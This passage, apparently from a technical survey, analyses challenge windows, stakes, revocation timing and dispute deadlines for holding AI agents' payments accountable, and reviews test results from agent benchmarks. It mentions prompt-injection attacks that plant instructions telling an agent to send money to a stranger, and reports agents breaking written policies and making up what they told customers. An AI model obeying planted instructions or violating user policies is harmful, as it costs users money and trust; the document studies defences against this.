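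The delay also grows slowly with the attacker's spending. Suppose, as a simplification, that only one claim in each group of four survives a round. Sorting out 1,024 claims then takes five rounds, and sorting out 1,048,576 takes ten, so an attacker who posts a thousand times as many claims only doubles the delay. Nehab and colleagues expect disputes to finish within two to five challenge periods. In *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, Coutinho and Teixeira (2025) give two limits on the delay under an attack costing billions of dollars, three weeks and three to five weeks. They say a defender needs only a laptop and one ether, which it gets back.

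The same kind of attack could freeze an agent provider's stake. If the bond is $40 for each $1,000 claim, someone could file ten false claims, lose $400 and keep $10,000 of the provider's money locked until the adjudicator has decided them all. The provider's best protection is a short time limit on those decisions. A short limit is easier to meet here than in a rollup, because the adjudicator can run a payment rule on a session record in less than a second once it has the evidence. The adjudicator should also decide claims in parallel, so that ten take no longer than one.

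### Paying to keep a challenge off the ledger

An attacker may be able to block a challenge without controlling the ledger. On Ethereum, a different participant assembles each block and chooses its transactions, so the attacker can bribe each participant to leave the challenge out.

Berger and colleagues model this as an auction. The window lasts T blocks and the defender has to get N transactions onto the ledger, at most one in each block. In every block, the defender offers a fee and the attacker sees it and decides whether to match it. The defender has a budget of D and the attacker has A. The attacker can always win if:

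A ≥ D(T − N + 1)/N

The defender's best plan is to offer D/N every time. The attacker can let N − 1 transactions through but has to block the rest, paying D/N in each of T − N + 1 blocks. A longer window favours the defender because the attacker pays for every block it controls, while the defender pays only when a transaction gets in.

For Arbitrum, Berger and colleagues assume a window of about 50,000 blocks, 60 transactions and an attacker who could steal $10 billion. The defender then needs about $12 million. This falls to $5.6 million if 2% of participants run default software that takes the highest fees, because the attacker has to fill the whole block to keep a transaction out. The $12 million would fall to under $1 million if about 20 participants could each insist on including a transaction, as one proposed change to Ethereum would allow.

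A small claim needs far less protection. In Hua and colleagues' system, a challenge takes one transaction, so N is 1 and the defender wins if D is more than A/T. Suppose a provider will spend up to $1,000 to avoid a $1,000 payout. With one block every 12 seconds, a seven-hour window contains 2,100 blocks. A buyer who offers a fee of 48 cents can then outlast the provider. The fee needed falls to 14 cents with a 24-hour window and rises to almost $16 with a 13-minute window. The risk of bribery is therefore little reason to make the window for small claims longer than a few hours.

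These figures come from a model that assumes each participant cares only about its current block and ignores the base fee, the part of Ethereum's transaction price that rises when blocks are full. They also apply only when a challenge goes directly to Ethereum. On a rollup, a sequencer decides the order of transactions and may be able to leave one out without paying anyone. Users of Arbitrum can get around this by sending the transaction through Ethereum, and anyone can force it into the sequencer's queue after a delay. A claim system on a rollup needs a window longer than any such delay. An attack on a much larger target could also block small claims by accident, which is another reason to extend deadlines when the ledger isn't working normally.

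### What a window before the action protects

If the window comes before the payment, a late challenge lets the money go, so the buyer needs to notice the pending payment quickly.

In the system proposed by Ramil and colleagues, a person gives an agent limited permission to act and can revoke it. An agent with altered software might try to complete a trade before the ledger records the revocation. To prevent this, the system holds each large trade for Δ blocks and sets this condition:

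Δ > λ

Here λ is the longest the ledger should need to finalise a transaction. If the agent submits a trade at block t₀, it can go through at t₀ + Δ. A revocation submitted at block r becomes final by r + λ, so it is certain to arrive in time only if:

r < t₀ + Δ − λ

The condition Δ > λ guarantees this for revocations submitted before the window opens, which is all the formal result covers. Its proof includes the stronger claim that a revocation submitted at any time up to the end of the window will be final before the trade goes through. That doesn't follow, because a revocation submitted in the last λ blocks of the window may become final too late.

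In the paper's example, Δ is 64 blocks and λ is about 20.

| Owner revokes | Revocation is final by | Trade can go through | Is the owner protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks after the trade is submitted | Block 25 | Block 64 | Yes |
| 43 blocks after | Block 63 | Block 64 | Yes |
| 50 blocks after | Block 70 | Block 64 | Not reliably |

Ramil and colleagues describe the case at 50 blocks as a race, which contradicts their own proof. The owner really has 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, out of a window of almost 13. On a ledger that took 60 blocks to finalise a transaction, the same window would still satisfy Δ > λ but leave the owner only 48 seconds.

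A better rule is to estimate how long the owner needs to react and add λ. If a buyer takes an hour on average to notice a pending payment, and the delays are exponential as in the earlier model, three hours is enough time to notice 95% of them. With a λ of four minutes, the payment would wait about three hours and four minutes. In the paper's example, only trades above $10,000 have to wait, so an $800 payment would go through at once.

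### Acting while claims are open

In Recourse, the agent can keep acting while people dispute its earlier work, as long as the locked money covers its total exposure. How much money this takes depends on how many actions are within their window at the same time. If every action stays exposed until its window closes, the average is:

collateral = actions per day × window in days × maximum payout

With five payments a day, a maximum payout of $1,000 and a 6.5-day window, about 33 payments are open at any time and the provider has to lock up about $33,000. At 8% a year, that costs about $1.45 per payment. With a seven-hour window, fewer than two payments are open on average, so $2,000 is usually enough and costs about nine cents per payment.

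With a 6.5-day window, the reserve of ten payouts in Bindschaedler and colleagues' examples would support only about 1.5 payments a day. A provider with a busier agent has to add money to the reserve, shorten the window or let payments queue.

These are averages, and a provider needs some extra money for busy days and disputes. If a customer files a claim on the last day and the dispute takes ten more days, $1,000 stays locked for those ten days. Recourse also freezes the bond if the record of a recovery step doesn't arrive by its deadline. Before signing, a provider should find out whether this freezes the whole bond or only the disputed payout, because a frozen bond can't support new actions.

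### Ways to shorten the wait

In the model for the purchasing agent, the best window doesn't depend on the size of the payment. The $800 appears in both costs, so changing it to $80 or $8,000 changes only the total. The model therefore doesn't directly support short windows for small payments and long ones for large payments, which designers often suggest. There could be other reasons to vary the window by value, such as a greater risk of bribery when more money is at stake. That would favor longer windows for large payments, but buyers may also notice large payments sooner, which would favor shorter ones. If a system does set a payment threshold, it should apply it to a running total so that an agent can't avoid it by splitting a payment.

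Tiers based on risk make more sense. If only 0.1% of payments break the rule, the best window in the model falls from 6.5 days to about 2.4 days. A provider could therefore use a shorter window for merchants the buyer has paid many times and a longer one for new merchants.

A third party can also advance the money. *Reliablocks* (Das, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes how services such as Across and Celer do this for people withdrawing money from a rollup. The customer gets the money before the usual seven days are over and pays a charge for the risk. At a hackathon, Das and colleagues also built a prototype that rates the reliability of results still open to challenge and derives an interest rate from the rating.

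For an agent's payments, the charge would probably be much higher. Suppose an $800 payment has to wait 6.5 days, and a third party pays the merchant at once. Interest at 8% a year is only $1.14. But if 1% of payments are forbidden and a successful challenge cancels them, the third party loses almost $8 on average unless it can get the money back from the merchant. On a rollup, the third party can reduce this risk by checking the result itself, but an agent's records are often private, so it would need access to them or would have to charge every customer for the average risk. If the third party could demand repayment from the buyer after a cancelled payment, the buyer would lose the main benefit of waiting.

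In some cases, cryptographic proofs can remove the wait for challenges. Whoever posts a result includes a validity proof that it is correct, and the ledger accepts the result only if the proof checks out. Censorship can delay the result but can't get a false one accepted. Coutinho and Teixeira say that rollups using these proofs settle in minutes or hours, and estimate the cost for a rollup of modest size at about $100,000 a week.

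Some newer rollups try to save this money by producing a proof only when someone posts a false result. Their supporters say that this also allows withdrawals within hours, because one proof settles the dispute. Coutinho and Teixeira, who work on Dave, disagree because an attacker who can block transactions for a week needs to block only that one proof, so under the usual assumptions the window still has to be a week. If the community decided that it needed to allow for only a day of censorship, both kinds of system could use a one-day window.

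For the purchasing agent, a proof could cover only the payment rule, which requires far less computation than the language model. Hua and colleagues suggest using such a proof to decide disputes. A provider could instead produce one for every session, showing that the committed record satisfies the rule. If the record contained the $800 payment, the provider couldn't produce the proof, and software could alert the buyer as soon as the proof was overdue, so the buyer wouldn't have to find the payment on a statement. But the proof wouldn't show whether the software had recorded the wrong merchant, so the system would still need a window for challenges based on outside evidence, long enough for a card statement to arrive.

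## Shutting out late and retroactive challenges

A provider can't reuse its stake while people may still dispute last year's payments, so at some point the system has to reject complaints, including some true ones. It also has to block retroactive challenges, which people bring after everyone has treated an action as settled or on grounds that didn't exist when the agent acted.

| What goes wrong | Example | Safeguard |
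|---|---|---|
| A valid complaint comes late | The buyer reports the payment in December | A filing deadline |
| The rule is newer than the action | The buyer takes a merchant off the list in April and challenges a March payment to it | A hash that fixes the rule before the action |
| Someone disowns a signature | The provider revokes its key in April and says the March record no longer counts | Proof of when the signer signed |
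| A decided matter comes back | The buyer loses and files the same claim again | One resolution per claim |

### Rules written after the action

In Hua and colleagues' system, the registered hashes prevent a provider from excusing a March payment by adding the merchant to its list in April. To use a different list, the provider has to register a new rule.

This gets expensive if the list changes often, because each rule has its own reserve, which stays locked for 30 days after the provider retires the rule. A provider that replaced the list every week and put $10,000 behind each version would have each reserve locked for 37 days, and about $53,000 locked up on average.

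*CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions and keeping evidence of them, handles policy changes differently. It records a commitment to the policy in force at each decision, and its receipts copy that commitment instead of recomputing it from the current policy file. The list could then change daily, and each payment would stay tied to the version that applied to it. But the provider could add a merchant one minute before paying it, so the buyer would also need a say in changes to the list.

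Fixing the terms when a dispute begins is too late to stop retroactive challenges. *Accord* (2026), an arbitration system on the Solana blockchain, freezes the terms and records a hash of the evidence when someone files. Neither side can then change the question mid-case, but a rule written after the agent acted and before the filing could still decide the dispute unless the parties had fixed their rules earlier.

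Late approvals should be treated like late rules, but late evidence should not. The publishing protocol of Tiltack and colleagues rejects an authentic authorization that comes at the wrong point in the sequence, and it distinguishes the time the evidence covers from the time someone checks it. An adjudicator deciding the $800 case in June should do the same. They can consider a card statement that arrived in April, because it shows what happened in March, but not a permission given in April.

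### Keys revoked after the action

Revoking a key means telling others to stop trusting its signatures, usually because someone may have stolen the key. If revocation cancelled everything the key had signed, a provider that expected a claim against it could revoke its own key and disown the records it had signed. But if old signatures always stayed valid, a thief could sign a false, backdated record.

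Sello, Figuera's receipt protocol, rejects receipts that the public log recorded at or after the key's revocation and accepts those recorded earlier. If a service revokes its key on April 10, a receipt that the log recorded on March 3 remains valid, but one dated March 3 and recorded on April 12 is rejected. The service can write any date in the receipt, but it can't change the time recorded by the log. Figuera describes this use of the log's time as new, although software publishers have long used independent timestamps for much the same purpose.

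The method has some weak points:

- If a thief took the key on April 1, forged receipts recorded before April 10 still pass.
- Services may send receipts to the log in the background, so Sello can reject a genuine one signed just before noon and recorded just after.
- Owners may use a copy of the key registry that is up to 24 hours old, and could accept a forged receipt during that time.
- Whoever runs the registry enters the revocation time. An operator that entered a time in the past could cancel genuine receipts, so a revocation should take effect no earlier than its own publication.

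Hua and colleagues' published procedure has no step for revoking a session's key, so the provider can't disown a checkpoint. But the checkpoints are undated. Someone who stole the private key after the session could sign a false checkpoint and give it to the user to file. The provider would then have to pay, because the genuine record wouldn't match the false checkpoint. The recording software should therefore delete the private key as soon as the session ends.

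Withdrawing an agent's permission to act also raises the question of which date counts. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes agents whose tool calls pass through several gateways, and divides a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, a sender queues it, the message is acknowledged, a receiver stores it, every gateway starts blocking the permission, and no forbidden action gets through during an observation period. The paper counts the revocation as complete only after the last two stages.

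Suppose the buyer withdraws permission at 10:00, the agent pays $800 at 10:12, and the last gateway starts blocking the agent at 10:20. The provider bears the cost of the delay if the withdrawal takes effect at 10:00 under the contract, and the buyer bears it if the withdrawal takes effect at 10:20. The earlier time makes more sense if the provider runs the gateways, since only the provider can make them faster.

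### One decision for each claim

If a buyer could file the same false claim repeatedly, it would eventually succeed because the provider would miss a deadline. If the provider misses 5% of its deadlines, 20 attempts would give the buyer a 64% chance of winning at least once. Hua and colleagues' contract prevents this by resolving each combination of session and rule only once.

The safeguard can also hurt honest buyers. A buyer who files without a signed checkpoint can lose if the provider deleted the payment from its record. Finding the checkpoint a week later doesn't help, because the contract has already resolved the claim, so a buyer should look for the newest checkpoint before filing.

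The combination of session and rule is also rather broad. If the agent pays unlisted merchants on ten days of a month-long session, the buyer collects $1,000 only once. If the provider loses a claim and leaves the session open, further payments to unlisted merchants in that session cost it nothing extra. Adding the record number to the combination would allow a claim for each payment, but the provider would need a larger reserve.

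Appeals allow a ruling to be reviewed without allowing unlimited new claims. In *Accord*, each appeal goes to a panel of 2N + 1 jurors, where N is the size of the previous panel, so a panel of three is followed by panels of seven and then 15. Contracts that query the result receive none until the ruling is final.

*RAILS* (2026), a design for settling purchases by agents, makes a decision final only when four conditions hold:

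1. The evidence is of a strong enough type.
2. The confidence in the verdict is above a minimum.
3. No conflict remains unresolved.
4. The appeal period has ended.

Until then, the payment system must be able to reverse the settlement. This is hard to guarantee once a buyer has received and spent cryptocurrency, so a system with appeals may have to hold the payout until they end. Hua and colleagues' system pays a funded claim as soon as the verdict arrives and allows no appeal, which is faster but leaves no way to correct a wrong verdict.

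### When the clock should start

A 30-day deadline means little until the contract says when the 30 days begin. A provider that controls the records can exploit any of the usual start dates.

| The clock starts at | How a provider could exploit it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Send the buyer no details of the payment until day 31 | Prompt notice of every payment |
| Publication of the record | Never publish, so that the window never opens, or publish only a hash, so that the clock runs while the buyer learns nothing | A penalty for late publication, and a record the buyer can read |
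| The end of the session | End the session at once, so that the window closes before a statement arrives | A deadline that also depends on notice |
| Discovery by the buyer | Bury the payment in a log of 10,000 entries, then argue that the buyer should have noticed it | A clear notice with the merchant's name and the amount |

Alves and colleagues start EigenAI's challenge window when the provider publishes a result. This suits an answer that others can rerun better than a payment on a private record, because a buyer can't challenge a payment they can't see.

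Starting the time limit when the buyer notices a payment is fairest to the buyer, but a contract cannot verify when that happened. A buyer who had known for months could claim to have found out yesterday.

Legal time limits can start from different events. In England and Wales, the Limitation Act 1980 generally gives a person six years from a breach of contract to sue. If the defendant deliberately concealed a relevant fact, the period starts only when the claimant discovers the concealment or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. For some negligence claims involving hidden damage, the Act allows three years from when the claimant had the knowledge needed to sue, usually with an outer limit of 15 years from the negligent act.

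Rules on credit card disputes are closer to what an agent system needs. Under Regulation Z in the United States, a cardholder's notice of a billing error has to reach the card issuer within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the error. If the $800 payment first appears on a statement sent on April 5, the deadline is June 4. Both sides can prove when the 60 days started, and they can't start before the cardholder has had a chance to see the charge. Whether paying an unapproved merchant counts as a billing error is a separate question.

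An agent system could do the same by starting the time limit when the buyer's software confirms receipt of a readable notice of the payment. It would also need a final deadline that applies even without confirmation, because a buyer could otherwise keep a claim open indefinitely by never confirming.

### The deadlines in Hua and colleagues' system

Hua and colleagues start the clock at the end of the session, when the software publishes the final commitment, a hash of the complete record. Their deadlines are:

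- The user can file until 30 days after the final commitment or 30 days after the provider retires the rule, whichever comes first. If there is no final commitment, only the retirement deadline applies.
- The provider has three days after filing to send its evidence.
- If the adjudicator gives no verdict, the user can withdraw the claim and recover the bond more than ten days after filing. The user can then file again if the filing deadline hasn't passed.
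- The provider can take back the reserve 30 days after retiring the rule, as long as no claim is open.

Suppose the buyer first sees the March 3 payment on a card statement that arrives on April 5. Whether the buyer can still challenge the payment depends on what the provider did in the meantime.

| Session ends | Provider retires the rule | Last day to file | Position on April 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
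| March 31 | No | April 30 | 25 days left |
| March 3 | No | April 2 | Three days late |
| March 31 | March 4 | April 3 | Two days late |
| Never | No | None | The buyer can file at any time |
| Never | March 4 | April 3 | Two days late |

A buyer can miss the deadline even if the provider acts in good faith. Opening a new session for each purchase is an ordinary way to run an agent, but a buyer who relies on monthly statements can then learn of a purchase too late to challenge it.

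Retiring the rule is a more serious problem. A provider that notices the violation on March 4 can retire the rule that day and bring the deadline forward by almost four weeks. Retirement ends the rule for new sessions, but a session already open may continue. If the agent makes a forbidden payment in that session on April 10, the filing deadline will already have passed, and the provider may have withdrawn the reserve. Using whichever deadline comes later would fix this, provided the reserve stays locked until the last session's deadline.

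While the rule is active, the buyer has no filing deadline if the final hash commitment is missing, and wins if it is still missing three days after filing. However, a buyer who files a false claim in the middle of a long job forces an honest provider to end the session within three days or lose.

A stalled adjudicator shortens the filing window in practice. If the deadline is April 30 and the buyer files on April 25, they can't withdraw the claim until after May 5, when it's too late to file again. To leave time to file again, they would have to file the first claim by about April 19. Someone who files later can only keep waiting or take back the bond and give up the claim. Allowing another ten days for a new claim after a stalled one would fix this.

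### Keeping the stake until disputes end

A buyer can win a dispute and still get nothing if the provider has already withdrawn the stake. The stake therefore has to stay locked for at least:

filing period + longest possible dispute

If buyers have 30 days to file, evidence takes three days and a decision takes, say, seven, the contract needs to hold the stake for 40 days. If it released the stake after 30 days, a buyer who filed on day 29 could win the claim but collect nothing, because the reserve would be empty.

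Hua and colleagues don't have to estimate how long the longest dispute will last, because the provider can't withdraw the reserve while a claim is open. This is safer than a fixed period when an adjudicator can stall. But if the reserve can't cover a proven claim, the contract marks the payout as owed and closes the claim, and it is unclear whether an owed payout still blocks withdrawal. If it doesn't, a provider with $600 left could withdraw it while still owing a buyer $1,000.

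The stake can also stay locked after the decision is final. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes this for prediction markets, where people bet on events and voters with stakes determine the outcome. The market becomes final as soon as the outcome is settled, but the voters' stakes can still be slashed for a further period. An agent system could similarly pay the buyer at once and keep the adjudicator's stake locked in case someone later proves a bribe. This reduces capacity, since money locked for old decisions can't back new ones. The paper leaves the length of the extra period to future work.

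Restaking, in which the same staked money backs several services, can release a provider's stake before the deadline for challenges. Hua and colleagues suggest that it could make reserves more efficient. EigenLayer, the best-known restaking system, set a withdrawal delay of 14 days when it introduced slashing in April 2025. A provider that relied only on this delay and requested its money on March 3 could have it by March 17, 44 days before the April 30 deadline. A service with a 30-day filing period would need its own, longer lock.

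### Releasing the stake gradually

EigenLayer's money stays open to slashing throughout the withdrawal delay. Shang and colleagues instead propose a gradual release. If a provider with stake S requests a withdrawal at time t₀ and the release takes τ days, the amount that can still be slashed at time t is:

B = S × (1 − (t − t₀)/τ)

At the midpoint, the remaining balance is half the stake. If each violation costs 20% of that balance, the penalty on a $10,000 stake falls from $2,000 at the start to $1,000 at the midpoint.

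This schedule suits a provider whose agent has been working steadily. Suppose each payment can be challenged for 30 days and the maximum payout is $1,000. If the agent made ten payments spread evenly over 30 days and then stopped, the possible claims expire at about the same rate as the stake is released. But if it made all ten payments on the last day, every claim stays open until 30 days after the agent stopped.

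| Days after the request | Stake left | Possible claims, payments spread evenly | Possible claims, all payments on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 15 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 27 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

A provider that plans to cheat and leave would do so on the last day. Even with steady work, the schedule leaves no money for disputes that continue after day 30.

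In Shang and colleagues' stress test with a weakened penalty, a provider that kept cheating during the gradual release still gained 6.7%. It gained 10% to 14% in two simpler systems without gradual release, so the full mechanism reduced the profit from cheating but didn't eliminate it.

The paper's advice on choosing the release period τ also seems to be wrong. The advice is that δ^τ should be at least δ*, where δ is the discount factor and δ* is the lowest value at which the mechanism deters cheating. With a δ of 0.95 and the paper's stress-test value of 0.9322 for δ*, τ can be at most about 1.4 days. Yet the paper uses 100 days in an example, and its main theorem implies that longer periods give better protection.

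A designer would do better to use the filing and dispute deadlines to work out when the last possible claim on each payment will have ended, and to release the money behind that payment then. The provider still gets its money back in stages, but not while a buyer may need it to cover a claim.

### Harm that appears after the deadline

A firm deadline frees the provider's capital, which matters because keeping $1,000 locked for a year at 8% costs $80. A guarantor that backs the provider also needs to know when its liability ends, and a merchant whose payment might be cancelled needs to know when it can spend the money.

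Bindschaedler and colleagues tell operators to keep evidence for longer than the contract's deadlines. In Recourse, if the evidence expires early, a claim that would have succeeded automatically may have to go to arbitration or follow the contract's default.

However, some harm takes months to appear. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger in March, the first sign may be a wave of fraud in September. The violation is still as easy to check as it was in March, but the deadline for challenging it has long passed. Short deadlines often do the most harm to people who had no way of knowing about the problem.

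A longer window for concealed actions would help some late claimants. The contract should require specific proof of concealment, such as a payment notice that left out the merchant or a record that doesn't match a signed checkpoint. Otherwise, every late claimant could allege concealment. The penalty for concealment should also be higher than for an ordinary violation, because a provider that only risks paying the same $1,000 later still has a reason to hide the agent's payment.

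Locking the full stake for a year would be impractical for most providers. An agent that makes five payments a day, each with a maximum payout of $1,000, would need more than $1.8 million to cover a year's payments. A smaller reserve just for concealed violations is more realistic, though it could run out if one fault affected many buyers. An insurer could cover the rest, but would probably want access to the records first.

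When the window closes, the buyer loses the claim on the stake but may still be able to sue the provider. A court can consider all the facts, including concealment and losses that no rule anticipated. But the buyer would generally have to prove a loss instead of collecting a fixed payout, and the provider's terms may cap damages. A lawsuit over an $800 payment may cost more than it recovers.

The buyer would also need the session record. If the provider deletes its copy the day after the filing deadline, the buyer has hashes but nothing to compare them with. The contract should require the provider to keep the record for as long as the buyer can sue, or to give the buyer a copy when the session ends.

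## What tests of complete systems found

Two teams have built complete systems for challenging an agent's actions and published test results. Hua and colleagues measured how often the session record proves a violation, while Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated how much harm would go uncompensated under Recourse. Neither test involved customers with real money at stake, so evidence about how people behave in disputes has to come from elsewhere, mainly prediction markets.

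### How often the record proves a violation

Hua and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and applied their checking programs to the recorded sessions:

- AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email telling it to send money to a stranger. It combines tasks and attacks in 949 ways.
- τ³-bench has 164 customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. The agent has to follow a written policy, for example by getting the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking.
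- ClawsBench has 60 office tasks in simulated workplace services. Its ten general rules include reading a document before sharing it outside the company.

The team wrote 19 lists of permitted recipients for AgentDojo. For the other two policies, it wrote one rule for each part that a program could check. The team tested two fairly small models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the first two benchmarks, and the OpenClaw agent, running the stronger GLM-5.2, on the third.

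To count the misses, the team also had to know which runs contained a violation. AgentDojo records whether an attack succeeded, so each successful attack counted as a violation. For the other two benchmarks, three language models judged whether each run contained a violation, and the team used the majority verdict. As a check, two people labelled 30 runs from each of these two benchmarks. The models' majority verdict matched theirs on 27 runs from τ³-bench and 24 from ClawsBench.

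The models found only one of the five violations that people found in the ClawsBench sample, even though the models and people agreed on 24 of the 30 runs. The models must also have flagged two runs that people considered clean. The ClawsBench labels are therefore a poor standard to measure against.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation | Detected with original logs | Detected with fuller logs | False alarms, original logs | False alarms, fuller logs |
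|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 251 (94.4%) | Not tested | 7 of 97 | Not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 148 (91.9%) | Not tested | 9 of 97 | Not tested |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 20 (16.3%) | 77 (62.6%) | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 29 (19.2%) | 87 (57.6%) | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
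| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

AgentDojo accounts for 399 of the 451 detections behind the 63.6%. On the other two benchmarks together, the system detected a violation in only 18% of the violating runs. When an agent sends money to an attacker, the recipient appears in the tool call, where a check against a list can catch it. In customer service, the violation often depends on what the customer agreed to, which is in the chat rather than in the tool call.

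To produce the fuller logs, the team changed the harness on τ³-bench and ClawsBench to record more information as data. On τ³-bench, the agent got a tool for asking the customer to approve an exact action. Detection on that benchmark rose from 18% to 60%, mostly because rules that used the tool's records caught 136 runs. The overall detection rate of 79.8% includes AgentDojo at its original rate. Without AgentDojo, it is 59%. The team also edited three sentences of the τ³-bench policy to mention the new tools, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the fuller logs.

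Better logging would not catch most of the remaining cases. In 81 of the missed τ³-bench runs, someone would have to judge whether the agent made up what it told the customer or got it from the customer or the tools.

The system can also flag the wrong fault. In 44 of the 49 τ³-bench runs detected with the original logs, it flagged a rule that the labelling models had also identified. In the other five, the user would collect for a breach that the labelling models hadn't found.

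The team ran the checks on every session, so these rates measure how often a challenge would succeed if somebody filed one. In actual use, the buyer has to notice a violation before challenging it. The purchasing agent's rule resembles AgentDojo's recipient lists, so the 93% average for that benchmark is the closest guide. If buyers noticed half of all violations, q would be about 47%, and the slash needed to deter the $800 theft would be about $1,710.

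### What false alarms and true ones would cost

Of the 22 false alarms with fuller logs, 15 arose because the user had approved a recipient only in the chat. The other seven came from rules that were ambiguous or too literal. In one ClawsBench run, the user named a file and asked the agent to share it with a colleague outside the company. The agent did so without opening the file, which broke the rule about reading documents first. Another agent reread a document several times while editing it and exceeded a limit on identical requests, which was meant for agents stuck in a loop.

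The count slightly overstates the problem, because two of the AgentDojo runs also contained real mistakes. In one, the agent sent money to the placeholder "UNKNOWN_IBAN".

Each false alarm is a claim that a user could win without a real violation. If 6.7% of clean sessions fail the check and the payout is $1,000, the bond has to exceed about $72 to make random challenges unprofitable, even if the provider never misses a deadline. A dishonest user could instead tell the agent in the chat to pay a new merchant and then challenge the payment. A bond doesn't deter a claim that is certain to win, so the system has to record the user's approval.

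True violations would cost the provider far more. GLM-4.7-Flash broke the τ³-bench policy in 123 of 164 runs, and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 151 of 163. The system could prove a violation in 12% of all the GLM runs with the original logs and in 47% with the fuller logs. If every affected customer filed one $1,000 claim, the fuller logs would raise the provider's average cost from $122 to $470 per session. No provider could sell customer service on those terms with these models. The provider also decides how much its harness records, so it has a financial reason to record little unless the contract says what the logs must contain.

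### Logging delay and fees

Recording and committing the evidence added less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than 80 with signed checkpoints. In OpenClaw, the signed checkpoints added 49 milliseconds. An average tool call there took 3.8 seconds, including the time the model took to write it, so the checkpoints slowed the agent by about 1.3%.

Publishing hashes on Base cost about half a cent per session or less with the default settings, and about a tenth of a cent if the software published only the final hash. With the defaults, a record waited about 12 seconds on average for the published hash that protects users without signed checkpoints. The longest wait in a Hermes session averaged 34 seconds. (Hermes is the other agent harness the team used.)

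The team also filed 16 challenges on Base itself. Filing cost about 0.5 cents, and the verdict cost about 0.2 cents. Each payout was worth only about three thousandths of a cent, far less than the fee for claiming it. The team played both user and provider. The trial shows that the contracts work, but not what users or providers would do with $1,000 at stake.

### Half the harm, and where the saving came from

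Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on simulated database work with injected faults and counted each wrongly deleted row as one unit of harm. All the systems received the same list of actions.

| System | Harm from actions that ran | Recovered | Compensated | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Authorization and local recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
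| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Centralized escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Over ten sets of simulations with different random seeds, Recourse left 49.8% less uncompensated harm than authorization with local recovery. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 62%.

But the systems did not run the same actions. In the example above, Recourse left 2,530 fewer units of harm than authorization with local recovery. Compensation accounts for 1,198 of these units. The other 1,332 were avoided because Recourse refused some actions that the other system allowed. Refusing a dangerous action is useful, but it requires neither a stake nor a ledger, and the harm figures leave out the value of any work that the refusals prevented. Adding only the 1,198 units of compensation to the other system's result would have reduced its harm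 by 24%.

Human approval with no recovery step left 3,967 units, also well below 5,000. The payouts covered only a third of the harm that remained after Recourse restored what it could.

The team also connected Recourse to real database and version control software and to a simulated cloud service, all on its own machine. Recourse rejected 19 of 60 test actions because they went outside the agreed scope. Recovery removed roughly half the harm from the actions it admitted.

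The team controlled all these environments, so it classed the receipts as L2 evidence, which Recourse's rules send to arbitration. The tests therefore didn't include an automatic payout on a receipt from an independent service. The team also used a stand-in for real arbitration because Kleros doesn't operate on the test network.

### Missing challengers, collusion and bursts

The stress tests started from a loss of 3,782 units. When nobody challenged claims, inflated ones went through and the loss rose to 18,853, about five times as much. With challengers present, the system rejected inflated claims and penalised those who made them. The factor of five depends on how much the simulated customers exaggerated, so it is only illustrative.

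Colluding challengers caused the opposite problem, with the system wrongly rejecting 58% of claims at a capture rate of 50%. The team modelled the capture of a watchers' vote but not attacks on UMA's token holders or Kleros's jurors, who might have to decide a real dispute.

A larger reserve helped only up to a point. Locking up half of one maximum payout left 6,260 units uncompensated, and locking up a full payout left 4,760. Any money beyond that sat idle because the cap on each claim was now the limit.

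This result applies to claims that arrive separately. When claims arrived together, a reserve of ten payouts covered eight claims but fell 2,983 units short for 16. A provider that relied only on the first result would reserve one payout and run out of money on the second simultaneous claim.

### The same result without a ledger

Recourse left as much harm uncompensated as ordinary centralized escrow, in which a trusted platform holds the money and applies the same payout rule. The amount was 2,470 units for both systems in the table, and 3,511 for both in another test with different approval settings.

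The match is expected, because Bindschaedler and colleagues gave both systems the same payout rule, reserve and faults, and their simulated platform always paid what it owed. It means that the ledger contributed nothing to the reduction in harm, which came from refusing some actions, agreeing on payouts in advance and locking up money to cover them.

According to the team, the ledger adds four other things:

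- Neutral custody: neither the provider nor a platform can withhold the locked money or take it back.
- Open challenge: no platform can stop a watcher from filing a dispute.
- Payment without the operator's consent: the contract pays a successful claim even if the provider refuses.
- Lasting records: the history of claims survives if the provider or platform closes.

The team derived these advantages from the design and didn't measure them. The team also contradicts itself on the last advantage, saying in one place that centralized escrow lacks all four and in another that outsiders can reconstruct an escrow platform's history. A platform could provide lasting records by giving both parties signed copies, so that advantage is the weakest reason to use a ledger.

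Cost looks like a strong argument against one, because the paper puts an undisputed claim on Base at $278. The calculation is:

1,854,097 gas × 50 gwei × $3,000 per ether = $278

The $278 figure assumes a gas price of 50 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). On Base's test network, the team measured 0.011 gwei, which lowers the figure to about 6 cents, still above the "sub-cent" cost that the paper states. The fees that Hua and colleagues paid on Base itself imply a price of about 0.006 gwei, or roughly 3 cents per claim. The one-time registration of the contract makes up 31% of the gas total.

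These figures exclude arbitrators' fees, UMA's bonds, the cost of locked capital and the charge for storing Base's data on Ethereum. Gas prices can rise sharply when a ledger is busy.

The choice then depends on how likely an escrow platform is to withhold a payout it owes. If that chance is r, the payout is P and the ledger adds k to the cost of each claim, the ledger is worth paying for when:

r > k/P

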